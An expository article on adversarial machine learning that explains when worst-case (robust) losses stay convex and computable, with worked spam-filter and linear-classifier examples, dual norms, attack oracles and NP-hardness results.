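# Convex losses in adversarial machine learning: when worst-case analysis can be computed efficiently

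## The learner, the attacker and what counts as an efficient computation

Adversarial machine learning studies learning systems, such as spam filters, that face someone with a reason to make them fail. A spam filter's operator collects messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate and turns each message into a vector x of numbers (which words it contains, how many links). The operator then solves an optimisation problem to choose weights that give few and small errors on the collection. A spammer who knows the weights has a different optimisation problem, which is to find the rewording that the filter gets most badly wrong among all those that would still sell the product.

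The learner and the attacker work with the same filter and the same formula, but their problems can differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose the spammer can add or leave out each of 100 innocuous words, which gives 2^100 possible messages, about 1.3 × 10^30. If the filter adds up one weight per word, the spammer can find the best message without trying them all, by including every word whose weight counts towards "legitimate" and leaving out the rest. If the filter also has weights for pairs of words, the right choice for one word depends on the choices for the others, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such filter. Training remains almost the same kind of problem, because the pair weights are added to the score just as the single weights are.

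The *learner*, usually called the "defender" in security writing, chooses the model's parameters θ. The *attacker* changes the data, and the *attack set* is the set of changes the attacker can make. A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an input x whose true label is y. The learner minimises the loss over θ. The *attack problem* is to maximise the loss over the attack set with θ fixed, and the maximum is the *robust loss*. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe call this second kind of problem worst-case analysis, or "pessimization". The variables are outside the designer's control, and possibly under an adversary's, so the designer checks whether even the worst value is tolerable and is safe if it is.

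### Convex sets and convex functions

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a line segment between points on opposite sides of the ring crosses the hole.

A function f is convex if its domain is a convex set and if, for any two points u and v in the domain and any t between 0 and 1,

f((1 − t)u + tv) ≤ (1 − t)f(u) + t f(v).

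The left side is the height of the graph at a point between u and v, and the right side is the height of the chord above the same point. So the graph never rises above its chords. Farina (2024), in *The special case of convex functions*, pictures a convex function as a bowl and proves two equivalent tests for convexity. A differentiable function on a convex domain is convex exactly when its graph lies on or above each of its tangents. A twice-differentiable function on an open convex domain is convex exactly when its matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalue at any point, which in one dimension means that the slope never decreases. A function is concave when its negative is convex.

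Convexity matters for training because every local minimum of a convex function is global. To see why, suppose u is a local minimum, so that no nearby point is lower, but some distant point v has f(v) < f(u). By the inequality above, the value of f a fraction t of the way from u to v is at most (1 − t)f(u) + t f(v), which is less than f(u) for every t above 0. There are therefore lower points arbitrarily close to u, which contradicts the assumption that u is a local minimum. If the problem has constraints, the set of permitted solutions must also be convex, so that the points between u and v satisfy them too.

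A learner with a convex loss therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, and the starting point of the search does not affect how good the final answer can be. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out that for non-convex problems, local search gives no information about how far its answer is from the best one. The converse of the theorem is false, because √|u| has a single minimum, at zero, but is not convex.

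### Three convex losses and one that is not

Much of the theory starts from a linear model. The parameters are a weight vector w, the score of an input x is the inner product w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the sign of the score is the prediction. (A constant offset fits in if every input has an extra coordinate equal to 1.) With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the product m = y(w·x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right. This product is the *margin*. The standard losses are then:

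- the squared loss, (y − w·x)², which also serves when y is an arbitrary real number;
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which logistic regression minimises;
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which the support vector machine minimises, usually together with a penalty on large weights;
- the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that its sum counts errors.

| Margin m | Squared | Logistic | Hinge | 0-1 |
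|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 1.31 | 2 | 1 |

The squared loss gives a slightly odd result in the first row, where it penalizes the filter for a message that the filter classified correctly by a wide margin. It is a loss for predicting numbers that is also used for classification.

The first three losses are convex in w because each is a convex function of the score, the score is linear in w, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Farina gives this rule, lists log(1 + e^u) among the basic convex functions, and notes that sums of convex functions are convex. Together, these facts imply that the logistic loss of a whole training set is convex in w. The hinge loss is the maximum of two functions that are each linear in w apart from a constant, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

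The 0-1 loss is not convex, even on a single example. For a message with x = 1 and y = +1, and a single weight w, the loss is 1 at w = −3 and 0 at w = 1. The chord between these points has height ½ at the midpoint w = −1, but the loss there is 1, which is above the chord. Worse for a learner, the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show which way to change the weight. Practitioners therefore replace it with one of the other three losses, although the learner can then claim only a weaker kind of guarantee.

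### Norms, balls and dual norms

An attacker without limits could swap the message for a different one entirely, so any analysis needs a budget. The usual budget is a bound on the length of the change δ that the attacker adds to x, and a norm is a way of measuring length. Three norms do most of the work:

- ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, the total change over all coordinates;
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), ordinary distance;
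- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any one coordinate.

The changes of norm at most ε form the *norm ball* of radius ε. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes, and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with corners on the axes at distance ε from the centre. All three are convex, and for the same ε the diamond lies inside the disc, which lies inside the square.

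The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of radius ε differ more in size as the dimension d grows. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball is at ℓ2 distance ε√d from the centre, which is 28ε for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels (d = 784). A robustness figure is therefore almost meaningless without the norm used to measure it.

Against a linear model with weights w, the attacker cares only about how far a change δ to the input can move the score, which is w·δ. The largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1 is the *dual norm* of w. For example, the dual norm of w = (3, −4) is 5 if δ is measured in the Euclidean norm and 7 if it is measured in the maximum norm.

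With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can move both coordinates by a full unit, and the best choice is δ = (1, −1), which gives 3 + 4 = 7, the ℓ1 norm of w. With an ℓ1 budget of 1, the attacker does best to change only the coordinate whose weight is larger in absolute value, so δ = (0, −1), which gives 4, the ℓ∞ norm of w. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the best change points along w, so δ = (0.6, −0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the ℓ2 norm of w. In general, with a budget of ε, the most the attacker can achieve is ε times the dual norm of w. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

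### What counts as efficient

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, here the number of coordinates and training examples. With 100 coordinates, a cubic algorithm takes on the order of a million steps, whereas no computer could try all 2^100 possible messages. Numerical methods stop at an approximate answer, so their running time also depends on the required accuracy, and *efficient* means polynomial in both the problem size and that accuracy.

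A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. That class includes thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which people have sought such an algorithm for decades without success, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-hardness describes a problem's worst instances, so many individual instances may still be easy.

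For a linear classifier, minimising the 0-1 loss means finding the hyperplane that misclassifies the fewest examples. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, credit Ben-David and colleagues (2003) with showing that this is NP-hard. The difficulty arises when no hyperplane separates the two classes without error; when one does, a learner can find it quickly. Xue and colleagues also tried an existing branch-and-bound solver, which searches systematically and discards regions that cannot contain the optimum, but it had not finished after several hours. Their own heuristic took 1.74 hours for 100 runs on a two-class image problem, or about a minute per run, while a single support vector machine took 0.003 hours, or about eleven seconds. The heuristic therefore took only about six times as long per run, but it is not guaranteed to find the best hyperplane.

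On the efficient side, three families of convex problem come up again and again:

- A *linear program* minimises a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities.
- A *second-order cone program* also permits constraints of the form ‖Az + b‖₂ ≤ c·z + d, where z is the vector of unknowns.
- A *semidefinite program* also permits the constraint that a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on z (up to constants) has no negative eigenvalue.

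Each family contains the one before it, and the wider families generally take more computation to solve. Training with the hinge loss belongs to the narrowest family. To write it in that form, we add one unknown sᵢ per message, require sᵢ ≥ 0 and sᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ), and minimise the sum of the sᵢ. At the optimum, each sᵢ equals the hinge loss of message i.

Guarding against the worst case can change which family a problem belongs to. Boyd and Vandenberghe take a linear program with a constraint a·z ≤ b, where the vector a is uncertain and may be any ā + Pu with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, an ellipsoid around ā. The constraint must hold for every such a. By the dual-norm calculation, the largest possible value of a·z is ā·z + ‖Pᵀz‖₂, so a single second-order cone constraint replaces infinitely many linear ones. The resulting problem is harder than the original linear program but can still be solved efficiently.

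The robust loss of a convex loss is itself convex, but convexity alone does not guarantee that it can be minimised efficiently. A minimisation algorithm has to compute the function's value, and usually its slope, at the points it visits. Computing the value of the robust loss means solving the attack problem, which may be NP-hard.

### Four kinds of attack

The attacker may change inputs after training. This is commonly called *evasion*, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) defines as manipulating input data so that a model makes incorrect predictions or decisions. The learner first commits to θ, and the attacker then picks the perturbation δ that maximises the loss for each message. The learner therefore chooses θ to minimise the sum over messages of max ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), where the maximum is over all δ in the attack set.

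In *poisoning*, the attacker acts before the learner trains. An attacker may need only a user account to poison a system that learns from its users. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes a game in which nature draws n clean examples, the attacker adds εn examples of any kind (ε is now a fraction of the data set rather than a radius), and the learner trains on all of them. The attacker's problem is now *bilevel*, meaning that one optimisation contains another, because the attacker judges each candidate set of bad examples only by the model the learner would train with it.

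Definitions of poisoning vary a little. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the distinction between evasion and poisoning to Biggio and colleagues, and cites a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, in which poisoning covers both training data and data that a deployed system consults. Limiting the term to training data keeps the order of moves clear.

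A *distribution shift* changes the population of future inputs as a whole. If the learner trained on last year's mail, the attack set contains every distribution of mail within a stated distance of last year's distribution. This limit applies to the whole population, so the attacker can change a few kinds of message a lot and leave the others alone. Ordinary drift in what people write can do the same damage as a deliberate attack, and a guarantee that holds for every distribution in the set covers both.

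Finally, people may respond to a model for *their own ends*. A shop may reword its newsletter so that customers receive it, without wanting the filter to err, and the change may even make the filter right more often. The worst case is too pessimistic a model of such a sender. A more natural model assumes that the sender chooses the wording that benefits it most, after accounting for the effort of rewriting. Boyd and Vandenberghe say that models of individuals as optimisers are very crude but often work very well. This model also changes the mathematics, because the learner's loss at the sender's optimum need not be convex in θ.

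Attackers also differ in how much they know. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* calls an attacker white-box if it knows the model, its parameters and the training data, and black-box if it has only partial knowledge and limited access. Worst-case analysis normally assumes the attacker has full knowledge. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details.

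### Convex in which variable?

A loss has at least two arguments, the parameters and the input, so a claim that the loss is convex must specify which one it is convex in. Suppose a model has one weight w and one input x, and the label is y = 1.

The squared loss (1 − wx)² is convex in each of w and x when the other is fixed. It is not jointly convex in (w, x), because the loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The same points show that the logistic and hinge losses are not jointly convex either.

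If the score is wx² instead of wx, the hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − wx²). This loss is still convex in w, because x² is constant when x is fixed, but it is not convex in x. When w = 1, for example, the loss is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 but 1 at the midpoint, x = 0. Any linear model on hand-made features can behave this way, including the filter with weights for pairs of words.

A loss can also be convex in the input but not in the parameters. If the score is uvx, the product of two weights and the input, then (1 − uvx)² is convex in x but not in (u, v), as the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) again show for x = 1. If the score is instead u·max(0, vx), which is a neural network with one hidden unit, the loss is convex in neither x nor (u, v).

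The learner minimises the loss over θ, so convexity in θ makes training tractable. The attacker maximises the loss over the input, which would be tractable for the same reason only if the loss were concave in the input. The standard losses of a linear model are instead convex in the input.

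## Why the worst-case loss stays convex and why finding the worst case can still be hard

Suppose the loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is convex in θ for every fixed data point. For a single message, write φ(θ) for the robust loss, which is the maximum of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) over all δ in the attack set. Then φ is convex too. To prove it, take any two parameter vectors u and v, any t between 0 and 1, and any δ in the attack set:

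ℓ((1 − t)u + tv; x + δ, y) ≤ (1 − t) ℓ(u; x + δ, y) + t ℓ(v; x + δ, y) ≤ (1 − t) φ(u) + t φ(v).

The first inequality holds because ℓ is convex, and the second holds because φ is the largest loss that any δ can cause. The right-hand side does not contain δ, so the bound holds for the δ that maximizes the left-hand side, which then equals φ((1 − t)u + tv).

The proof holds for any attack set, whether it is a ball, a ring or a list of 2^100 messages. Steinhardt and colleagues likewise note that their robust loss for poisoning is convex even if the attacker chooses from a discrete set. The proof does require the attacker to maximise the learner's own loss.

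### A slope for the robust loss

The maximum of several smooth functions can have kinks, where it has no single slope. For example, |w| is the maximum of w and −w and has a kink at zero. For a convex function, a *subgradient* can take the place of the slope. A vector g is a subgradient of φ at θ if φ(v) ≥ φ(θ) + g·(v − θ) for every v. This means g is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at θ and never rises above it. At the kink of |w|, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

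The learner can find a subgradient of the robust loss by solving the attack problem at θ, holding the worst change δ* fixed and differentiating the ordinary loss with respect to θ. Call the result g. For every v,

φ(v) ≥ ℓ(v; x + δ*, y) ≥ ℓ(θ; x + δ*, y) + g·(v − θ) = φ(θ) + g·(v − θ).

The middle step holds because a convex function lies on or above its tangents, and the last step holds because δ* is the worst change at θ. The learner does not need to know how δ* depends on θ.

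Danskin's theorem gives the complete set of subgradients of the worst-case loss φ. The version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) applies when the attack set is closed and bounded, and the loss is convex and differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient. The subgradients of φ at θ are then the gradients of the loss at the worst changes and all weighted averages of those gradients. Cevher adds in *Optimization Challenges in Adversarial Machine Learning* that if there is only one worst change, φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient equals the gradient of the loss at that change.

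A step against a subgradient can nevertheless increase the robust loss. Suppose a message has label y = 1 and the attacker can make it either x = (1, 2) or x = (1, −2). At w = (0, 0), the hinge loss is 1 for both, so both are worst cases. If the learner uses (1, 2), the gradient is (−1, −2), and a step of size 0.1 leads to w = (0.1, 0.2). The loss on (1, 2) falls to 0.5, but the loss on (1, −2) rises to 1.3, so the robust loss rises from 1 to 1.3. The step still brings w closer to (1, 0), where the robust loss is zero, reducing the distance from 1 to about 0.92.

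A step against the gradient at a worst-case input can increase the robust loss, even when that gradient is not zero. Researchers in the field got this wrong for some years after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) derived from Danskin's theorem that such a step reduces the loss. Cevher's slides repeat the claim. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues corrected it in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), which Cevher co-wrote. For a convex loss the mistake does little harm, because the training guarantee depends on the distance to the best parameters, not on the loss falling at every step.

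### Training with an attack oracle

An *attack oracle* is a procedure that solves the attack problem for any θ the learner gives it. With such an oracle, training repeats four steps:

1. Call the oracle at the current θ to get the worst change for each message.
2. Average the gradients of the ordinary loss at the changed messages, which gives a subgradient g.
3. Move from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size.
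4. If the new point is outside the convex set of permitted parameters, project it, which means moving to the nearest permitted point.

After T rounds, the learner returns the average of the parameter vectors it has visited.

To see how good the average is, let φ now be the average robust loss over the messages. Let θ* be the best permitted parameter vector, R a bound on its distance from the starting point, and G a bound on the length of every subgradient. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point in the set, so after one step the squared distance to θ* is at most

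‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η g·(θ − θ*) + η²G².

The subgradient inequality with v = θ* gives g·(θ − θ*) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ*), where the right side is the excess loss at θ. Each step therefore reduces the squared distance to θ* by at least 2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ*)) − η²G². The squared distance starts at no more than R² and cannot be negative, so the excess losses over T rounds sum to at most R²/(2η) + TηG²/2. With η = R/(G√T), the average excess loss is at most RG/√T, and by convexity the excess loss at the averaged parameters is no larger.

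If R = 10 and G = 5, reaching an excess of at most 0.1 takes 250,000 rounds. The bound depends on the number of coordinates only through R and G. Cevher lists the same 1/√T rate for convex functions with kinks when the algorithm sees only a random estimate of the subgradient, so the learner can attack one randomly chosen message per round instead of all of them. Accelerated methods achieve a 1/T² rate on smooth convex functions with exact gradients, but taking the maximum over attacks generally creates kinks, so that rate does not apply.

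Now suppose the oracle is off by up to α, so the change it returns has a loss of at least φ(θ) − α. The chain of inequalities for the subgradient still holds with φ(θ) − α in place of φ(θ), and the final excess is at most RG/√T + α. The errors don't build up over the rounds, but they do affect the loss reported at the end. If the oracle is accurate to 0.05 and finds a loss of 0.30 at the final parameters, the true robust loss could be as high as 0.35.

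A learner with no bound on α has no guarantee. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a wrong answer to the attack problem can give a zero direction, which stops training. In the two-message example with w = (1, 1), the input (1, 2) has margin 3, so its hinge loss and gradient are both zero. If a poor attack returned this input, training would appear finished, although the loss on (1, −2) is 2.

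### An oracle for spam

*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) builds a learning method around this separation between training and attack. The learner lists transformations that should not change the label, such as rewriting "Viagra" as "V1agra", and minimises a margin loss under the worst of them. The transformations have to be local, since a 6 rotated too far becomes a 9, and a couple of edits turn "Viagra" into "diagram". The loss is convex for any set of transformations, and the learner needs only "a computational recipe" for finding the worst one.

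In the spam experiment, the attacker can multiply the counts of up to K words in a message by factors between l and u. With K = 10 and a vocabulary of 206,908 words, there are about 4 × 10^46 ways to choose the ten words, even before choosing the factors. The worst choice is still easy to find. Word i contributes y wᵢxᵢ to the margin. If this contribution is positive, the attacker multiplies the count by l, which reduces the margin by (1 − l) times the contribution. If it is negative, the attacker multiplies the count by u, which reduces the margin by (u − 1) times the contribution's absolute value. The optimal attack changes the K words that give the largest reductions, and sorting finds them in time proportional to d log d for d words.

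| Training loss | Accuracy on test messages |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% |
| Worst case, deleting up to 14 words | 81.73% |
| Worst case, scaling up to 10 words by 0.5 to 8 | 83.71% |

These accuracies were measured on ordinary test mail, so they show that worst-case training helped the filter generalise, but they don't measure how well it withstands the attack. The computational gain is clearer. Globerson and Roweis had earlier handled word deletion by solving one quadratic program with a variable for every pair of example and feature, or about 10^7 variables for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Teo and colleagues instead call the oracle one example at a time. They also penalise large weights, so the error of their online algorithm shrinks like (log T)/T, faster than 1/√T.

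### An oracle for the learner

The oracle can also be a solver for the ordinary, non-robust problem. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) uses such a solver on the robust version, to avoid having to solve a harder class of problem. For example, a quadratic program with ellipsoidal uncertainty becomes a semidefinite program. According to the paper, the largest quadratic programs that solvers could handle were two to three orders of magnitude larger than the largest semidefinite programs. Robust network-flow problems likewise lose the structure that makes ordinary ones fast to solve.

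Their first algorithm calls the solver on the current value of the uncertain data, moves the data one gradient step in the direction that hurts the resulting solution most, and repeats. It returns the average of the solutions. Let D be the diameter of the uncertainty set and G a bound on the gradients with respect to the data. A standard result in online learning shows that, over T rounds, the sequence of data does on average at most GD/√T less harm than the most harmful fixed value in hindsight. The solver satisfies the constraints to within ε in every round, so after G²D²/ε² rounds the averaged solution satisfies them to within 2ε for every possible value of the data. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) later changed the solver to minimise the objective directly, which avoids a binary search over its optimal value.

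The gradient steps work only if the constraints are concave in the uncertain data and the uncertainty set is convex. In other cases, Ben-Tal and colleagues replace the gradient step with a "pessimization oracle", which is an attack oracle, and apply it to randomly perturbed sums of the past rounds. An error of ε in this oracle adds at most 2ε per round to the regret, and the final guarantee, which holds with high probability, weakens from 2ε to 4ε. The method therefore also needs a solver for attack problems that are not concave.

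### Maximising a convex function

Any general method for robust training must also be able to solve the attack problem, which is to compute the worst-case loss at fixed parameters. Suppose an algorithm could efficiently compute the minimum of the robust loss φ over any convex set of parameters. Given a set containing only one point θ₀, it would return φ(θ₀), which solves the attack problem at θ₀. So if the attack problem is NP-hard, the general problem of robust training is NP-hard too, even when φ is convex.

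Ben-Tal and colleagues say that their approach applies even when the robust problem is NP-hard, and give robust semidefinite programming as an example. But the constraints in their example are linear in the uncertain data, so the worst case is a Euclidean norm and the example is not one of the NP-hard cases.

The attacker often has to maximise a function that is convex in δ, which is generally harder than minimising one. On a line segment, a convex function never rises above its chord, so it is largest at one of the two ends. Over a closed and bounded convex set, the maximum therefore occurs at an extreme point, which is a point that is not strictly between two other points of the set. There may be many extreme points, and local search can stop at one where the loss is below its maximum. For example, the function (δ + 0.1)² on the interval from −1 to 1 has a local maximum of 0.81 at −1 and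 its true maximum of 1.21 at 1. An attacker that starts at −0.5 and moves uphill stops at −1 and misses the true maximum.

How hard it is to find the worst case depends on the attack set. In 100 dimensions, the ℓ1 ball has 200 corners, so the attacker can find the worst case for any convex loss by trying them all. The ℓ∞ ball has 2^100 corners, which is too many to try. The ℓ2 ball has infinitely many extreme points, but Ben-Tal and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for maximising a convex quadratic over it, a task known as the trust region subproblem. The worst case over the ℓ∞ ball is also easy to find for a linear model with a single output, because a formula gives the attacker's best corner.

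### The triangle

For the filter with weights for pairs of words, finding the worst attack can be NP-hard even though the loss looks simple. Let δᵢ = 1 if the spammer includes word i and δᵢ = −1 if not. Then (δᵢ − δⱼ)² is 4 if the message contains exactly one of the words i and j, and 0 otherwise. Let the score for "legitimate" be the sum of θᵢⱼ(δᵢ − δⱼ)² over all pairs. The hinge loss on a spam message, max(0, 1 + score), is still convex in θ.

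Any graph with one vertex per word defines a set of weights, with θᵢⱼ = 1 if an edge joins words i and j and θᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise. The spammer wants to divide the words into two groups, included and excluded, with as many edges as possible between them. This is MAX-CUT, a classic NP-hard problem. Allowing fractional values between −1 and 1 would not make it easier, because the score at these weights is convex in δ, so its maximum is still at a corner of the box.

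The smallest interesting graph is a triangle, for which the attack problem is to maximise

(δ₁ − δ₂)² + (δ₁ − δ₃)² + (δ₂ − δ₃)²

with each δᵢ between −1 and 1. Two of the three words must be in the same group, so at most two edges run between the groups, and the maximum is 2 × 4 = 8. There is another way to see this, which is useful for what comes next. The expression equals 3(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²) − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)². At a corner, the first term is 9, and the sum of three numbers that are each 1 or −1 is odd, so its square is at least 1.

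For large graphs, checking every corner is infeasible, but a *relaxation* gives an upper bound. In this example, it replaces the three numbers with three vectors of length at most 1, and the squared differences with squared distances. The attacker's original choices are still available, since a number is a one-dimensional vector, but the relaxation adds many others. By the same identity, the total is at most 9 minus the squared length of the sum of the vectors. Three unit vectors in a plane at angles of 120° sum to zero, so the relaxation's maximum is exactly 9.

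The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, because it involves only the inner products of the vectors, and a symmetric matrix is a table of inner products exactly when it has no negative eigenvalue. Its value proves that no attack can push the score above 9, so an operator who can tolerate a score of 9 is safe. In fact no attack can push the score above 8.5, but the relaxation does not prove this, so an operator who can tolerate only 8.5 cannot learn from it that they are safe.

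### When the loss is concave in the attacker's variable

If the loss is concave in δ and the attack set is convex, the attacker has no bad local maxima to get stuck in. If the loss is also convex in θ, the permitted parameters form a convex set, and the usual conditions of continuity and boundedness hold, the minimax theorem says that

min over θ of max over δ = max over δ of min over θ.

The right-hand side can be smaller, because there the learner chooses after seeing the attack. Take the loss (θ − δ)², with both variables between −1 and 1. A learner who moves first does best with θ = 0, which has a worst-case loss of 1, while a learner who moves second can set θ = δ and lose nothing. The theorem does not apply because this loss is convex rather than concave in δ. With the loss θδ, which is linear in each variable, both sides are 0.

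When the theorem applies, the two parties can take gradient steps in turn or together, and neither has to solve its problem completely in each round. But simple simultaneous steps can move away from the solution. On the loss θδ without constraints, steps of size 0.1 increase the distance between (θ, δ) and the solution (0, 0) by about half a percent each time. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to step from the original point. In this example, that reduces the distance by about half a percent each time. For smooth losses that are convex in θ and concave in δ, Cevher states that the extra-gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε steps to reach accuracy ε, compared with 1/ε² for the subgradient method.

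An attacker who chooses probabilities instead of a single change always has a concave maximization problem, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities. This is important for shifts in distribution, but it doesn't make the worst case easier to find for the spam filter with pair weights. The spammer would have to choose 2^100 probabilities, and an optimal choice puts all the probability on one worst message, which the spammer would still have to find.

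| | Attack problem efficient | Attack problem NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss convex in θ** | The learner can get as close as it likes to the best robust loss and certify the result. Example: a linear model with one output and a norm ball. | The robust loss is convex, but nobody can compute it efficiently in general. Attacks give lower bounds and relaxations give upper bounds. Example: the filter with pair weights. |
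| **Loss not convex in θ** | The learner can compute the robust loss of any given model, but training may stop at a poor local minimum. Example: the squared loss with score uvx. | The learner has neither guarantee in general. Example: most neural networks. |

Losses that are concave in δ over a convex attack set belong in the left-hand column, and the minimax theorem covers those in the top row. In the bottom right cell, the difficulty goes beyond the failure of two separate methods. Cevher quotes a result that, for smooth losses with neither property, even deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard.

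## Linear models with a single output

The loss of a linear model depends on the input only through the score w·x, so a change δ to the input affects the loss only by adding w·δ to the score. Over a norm ball of radius ε, w·δ takes every value from −ε‖w‖* to ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w. Finding the worst-case change therefore means maximising a function of one variable over an interval.

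A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so the attacker only has to compare two values. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove this for every norm and every convex loss that meets a mild continuity condition. For the standard losses, even the comparison is unnecessary. The hinge and logistic losses never increase with the margin m = y(w·x), so the attacker lowers the margin as far as it will go, which is by ε‖w‖*. The squared loss depends only on the size of the residual y − w·x, so the attacker pushes the score further from the label and adds ε‖w‖* to that size. The robust losses are therefore:

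- squared: (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)²;
- hinge: max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖*);
- logistic: log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖*)).

The worst-case hinge, logistic and squared losses are all convex in w. This follows from the argument about maxima, and also directly from the formulas. The margin m is linear in w and every norm is convex, so −m + ε‖w‖* is convex. The hinge and logistic losses apply a convex, non-decreasing function to this quantity, which preserves convexity. For the squared loss, |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖* is convex and non-negative, and squaring is convex and increasing on the non-negative numbers, so the result is convex.

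Convexity depends on the sign in front of the norm. If the changes helped the learner, the hinge loss would be max(0, 1 − m − ε‖w‖*). With a single weight, x = 0 and ε = 1, that loss is 0 at w = −1 and w = 1 but 1 at their midpoint, w = 0, so it isn't convex.

The attack on the 0-1 loss is just as easy to compute, because that loss never increases with the margin either. The attacker can cause an error whenever m is below ε‖w‖*. But training with the 0-1 loss remains NP-hard. The situation is reversed for the pair-weight filter.

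### A numerical example

With weights w = (3, −4), input x = (1, 0) and label y = 1, the margin is 3. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.1.

| Norm of the attack | Dual norm of w | Worst change δ | Worst margin | Logistic loss | Budget that brings the margin to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | (0, 0) | 3 | 0.049 | – |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 2.3 | 0.096 | 0.43 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | (−0.06, 0.08) | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.60 |
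| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, 0.1) | 2.6 | 0.072 | 0.75 |

The last column, m/‖w‖*, is an exact certificate because no smaller budget can change the prediction and any larger one can. The hinge loss is zero in every row because the margin stays above 1.

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives the worst change to an example under an arbitrary norm, so a learner can add it to each example inside an ordinary gradient-descent loop. Under ℓ∞, this change moves each coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of −y times that coordinate's weight. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015, produces the same change. The method is a heuristic for neural networks but finds the exact worst case for a linear model.

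With the squared loss, the residual on this example is 1 − 3 = −2, so the worst ℓ∞ attack raises the score from 3 to 3.7 and the loss from 4 to 2.7² = 7.29. This attack makes a correct prediction more confident. A learner who uses the squared loss for classification therefore protects examples with a margin above 1 against attacks that increase the margin, rather than those that could cause a misclassification.

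### Deleting features

The argument also applies to attack sets other than norm balls. For any attack set, the worst margin is m plus the smallest value of y(w·δ) over the set, so the attack problem is easy whenever the attacker can efficiently optimise a linear function over the set, even if the set is discrete.

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) studies an attacker who sets up to K features of each example to zero. As with the spammer who rescales word counts, the worst attack can be found by sorting. It deletes the K features with the largest contributions ywⱼxⱼ to the margin. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1 and −2, the margin is 7, and an attacker with K = 2 removes 5 + 3 = 8, leaving a margin of −1. The sum of the K largest contributions is convex in w because it is the maximum of linear functions of w, one for each set of K features.

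Globerson and Roweis want to hand the whole training problem to a standard solver, but the maximum inside the minimum is in the way. They remove it in two steps. First, they let the attacker delete fractions of features. This changes nothing, because a linear function still reaches its maximum at a corner, where every feature is either kept or deleted. The attack problem is then a linear program, and they replace it with its dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value:

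minimise Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ ywⱼxⱼ.

The variable z acts as a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. In the example, z = 3 gives v = (2, 0, 0, 0) and a total of 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, the correct answer. A bad choice such as z = 4 gives 9, which is too high but never too low. The learner can therefore choose w, z and v together, since minimising the total loss drives each bound down to the true worst case:

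minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ)

under the same constraints for every example i, where C sets the weight of the losses against the penalty. As written, the program forces the attacker to delete exactly K features, and adding zᵢ ≥ 0 allows fewer. It is a convex quadratic program, but it has on the order of nd variables for n examples and d features, against n + d for an ordinary support vector machine. Globerson and Roweis found it practical for n and d of around 1,000.

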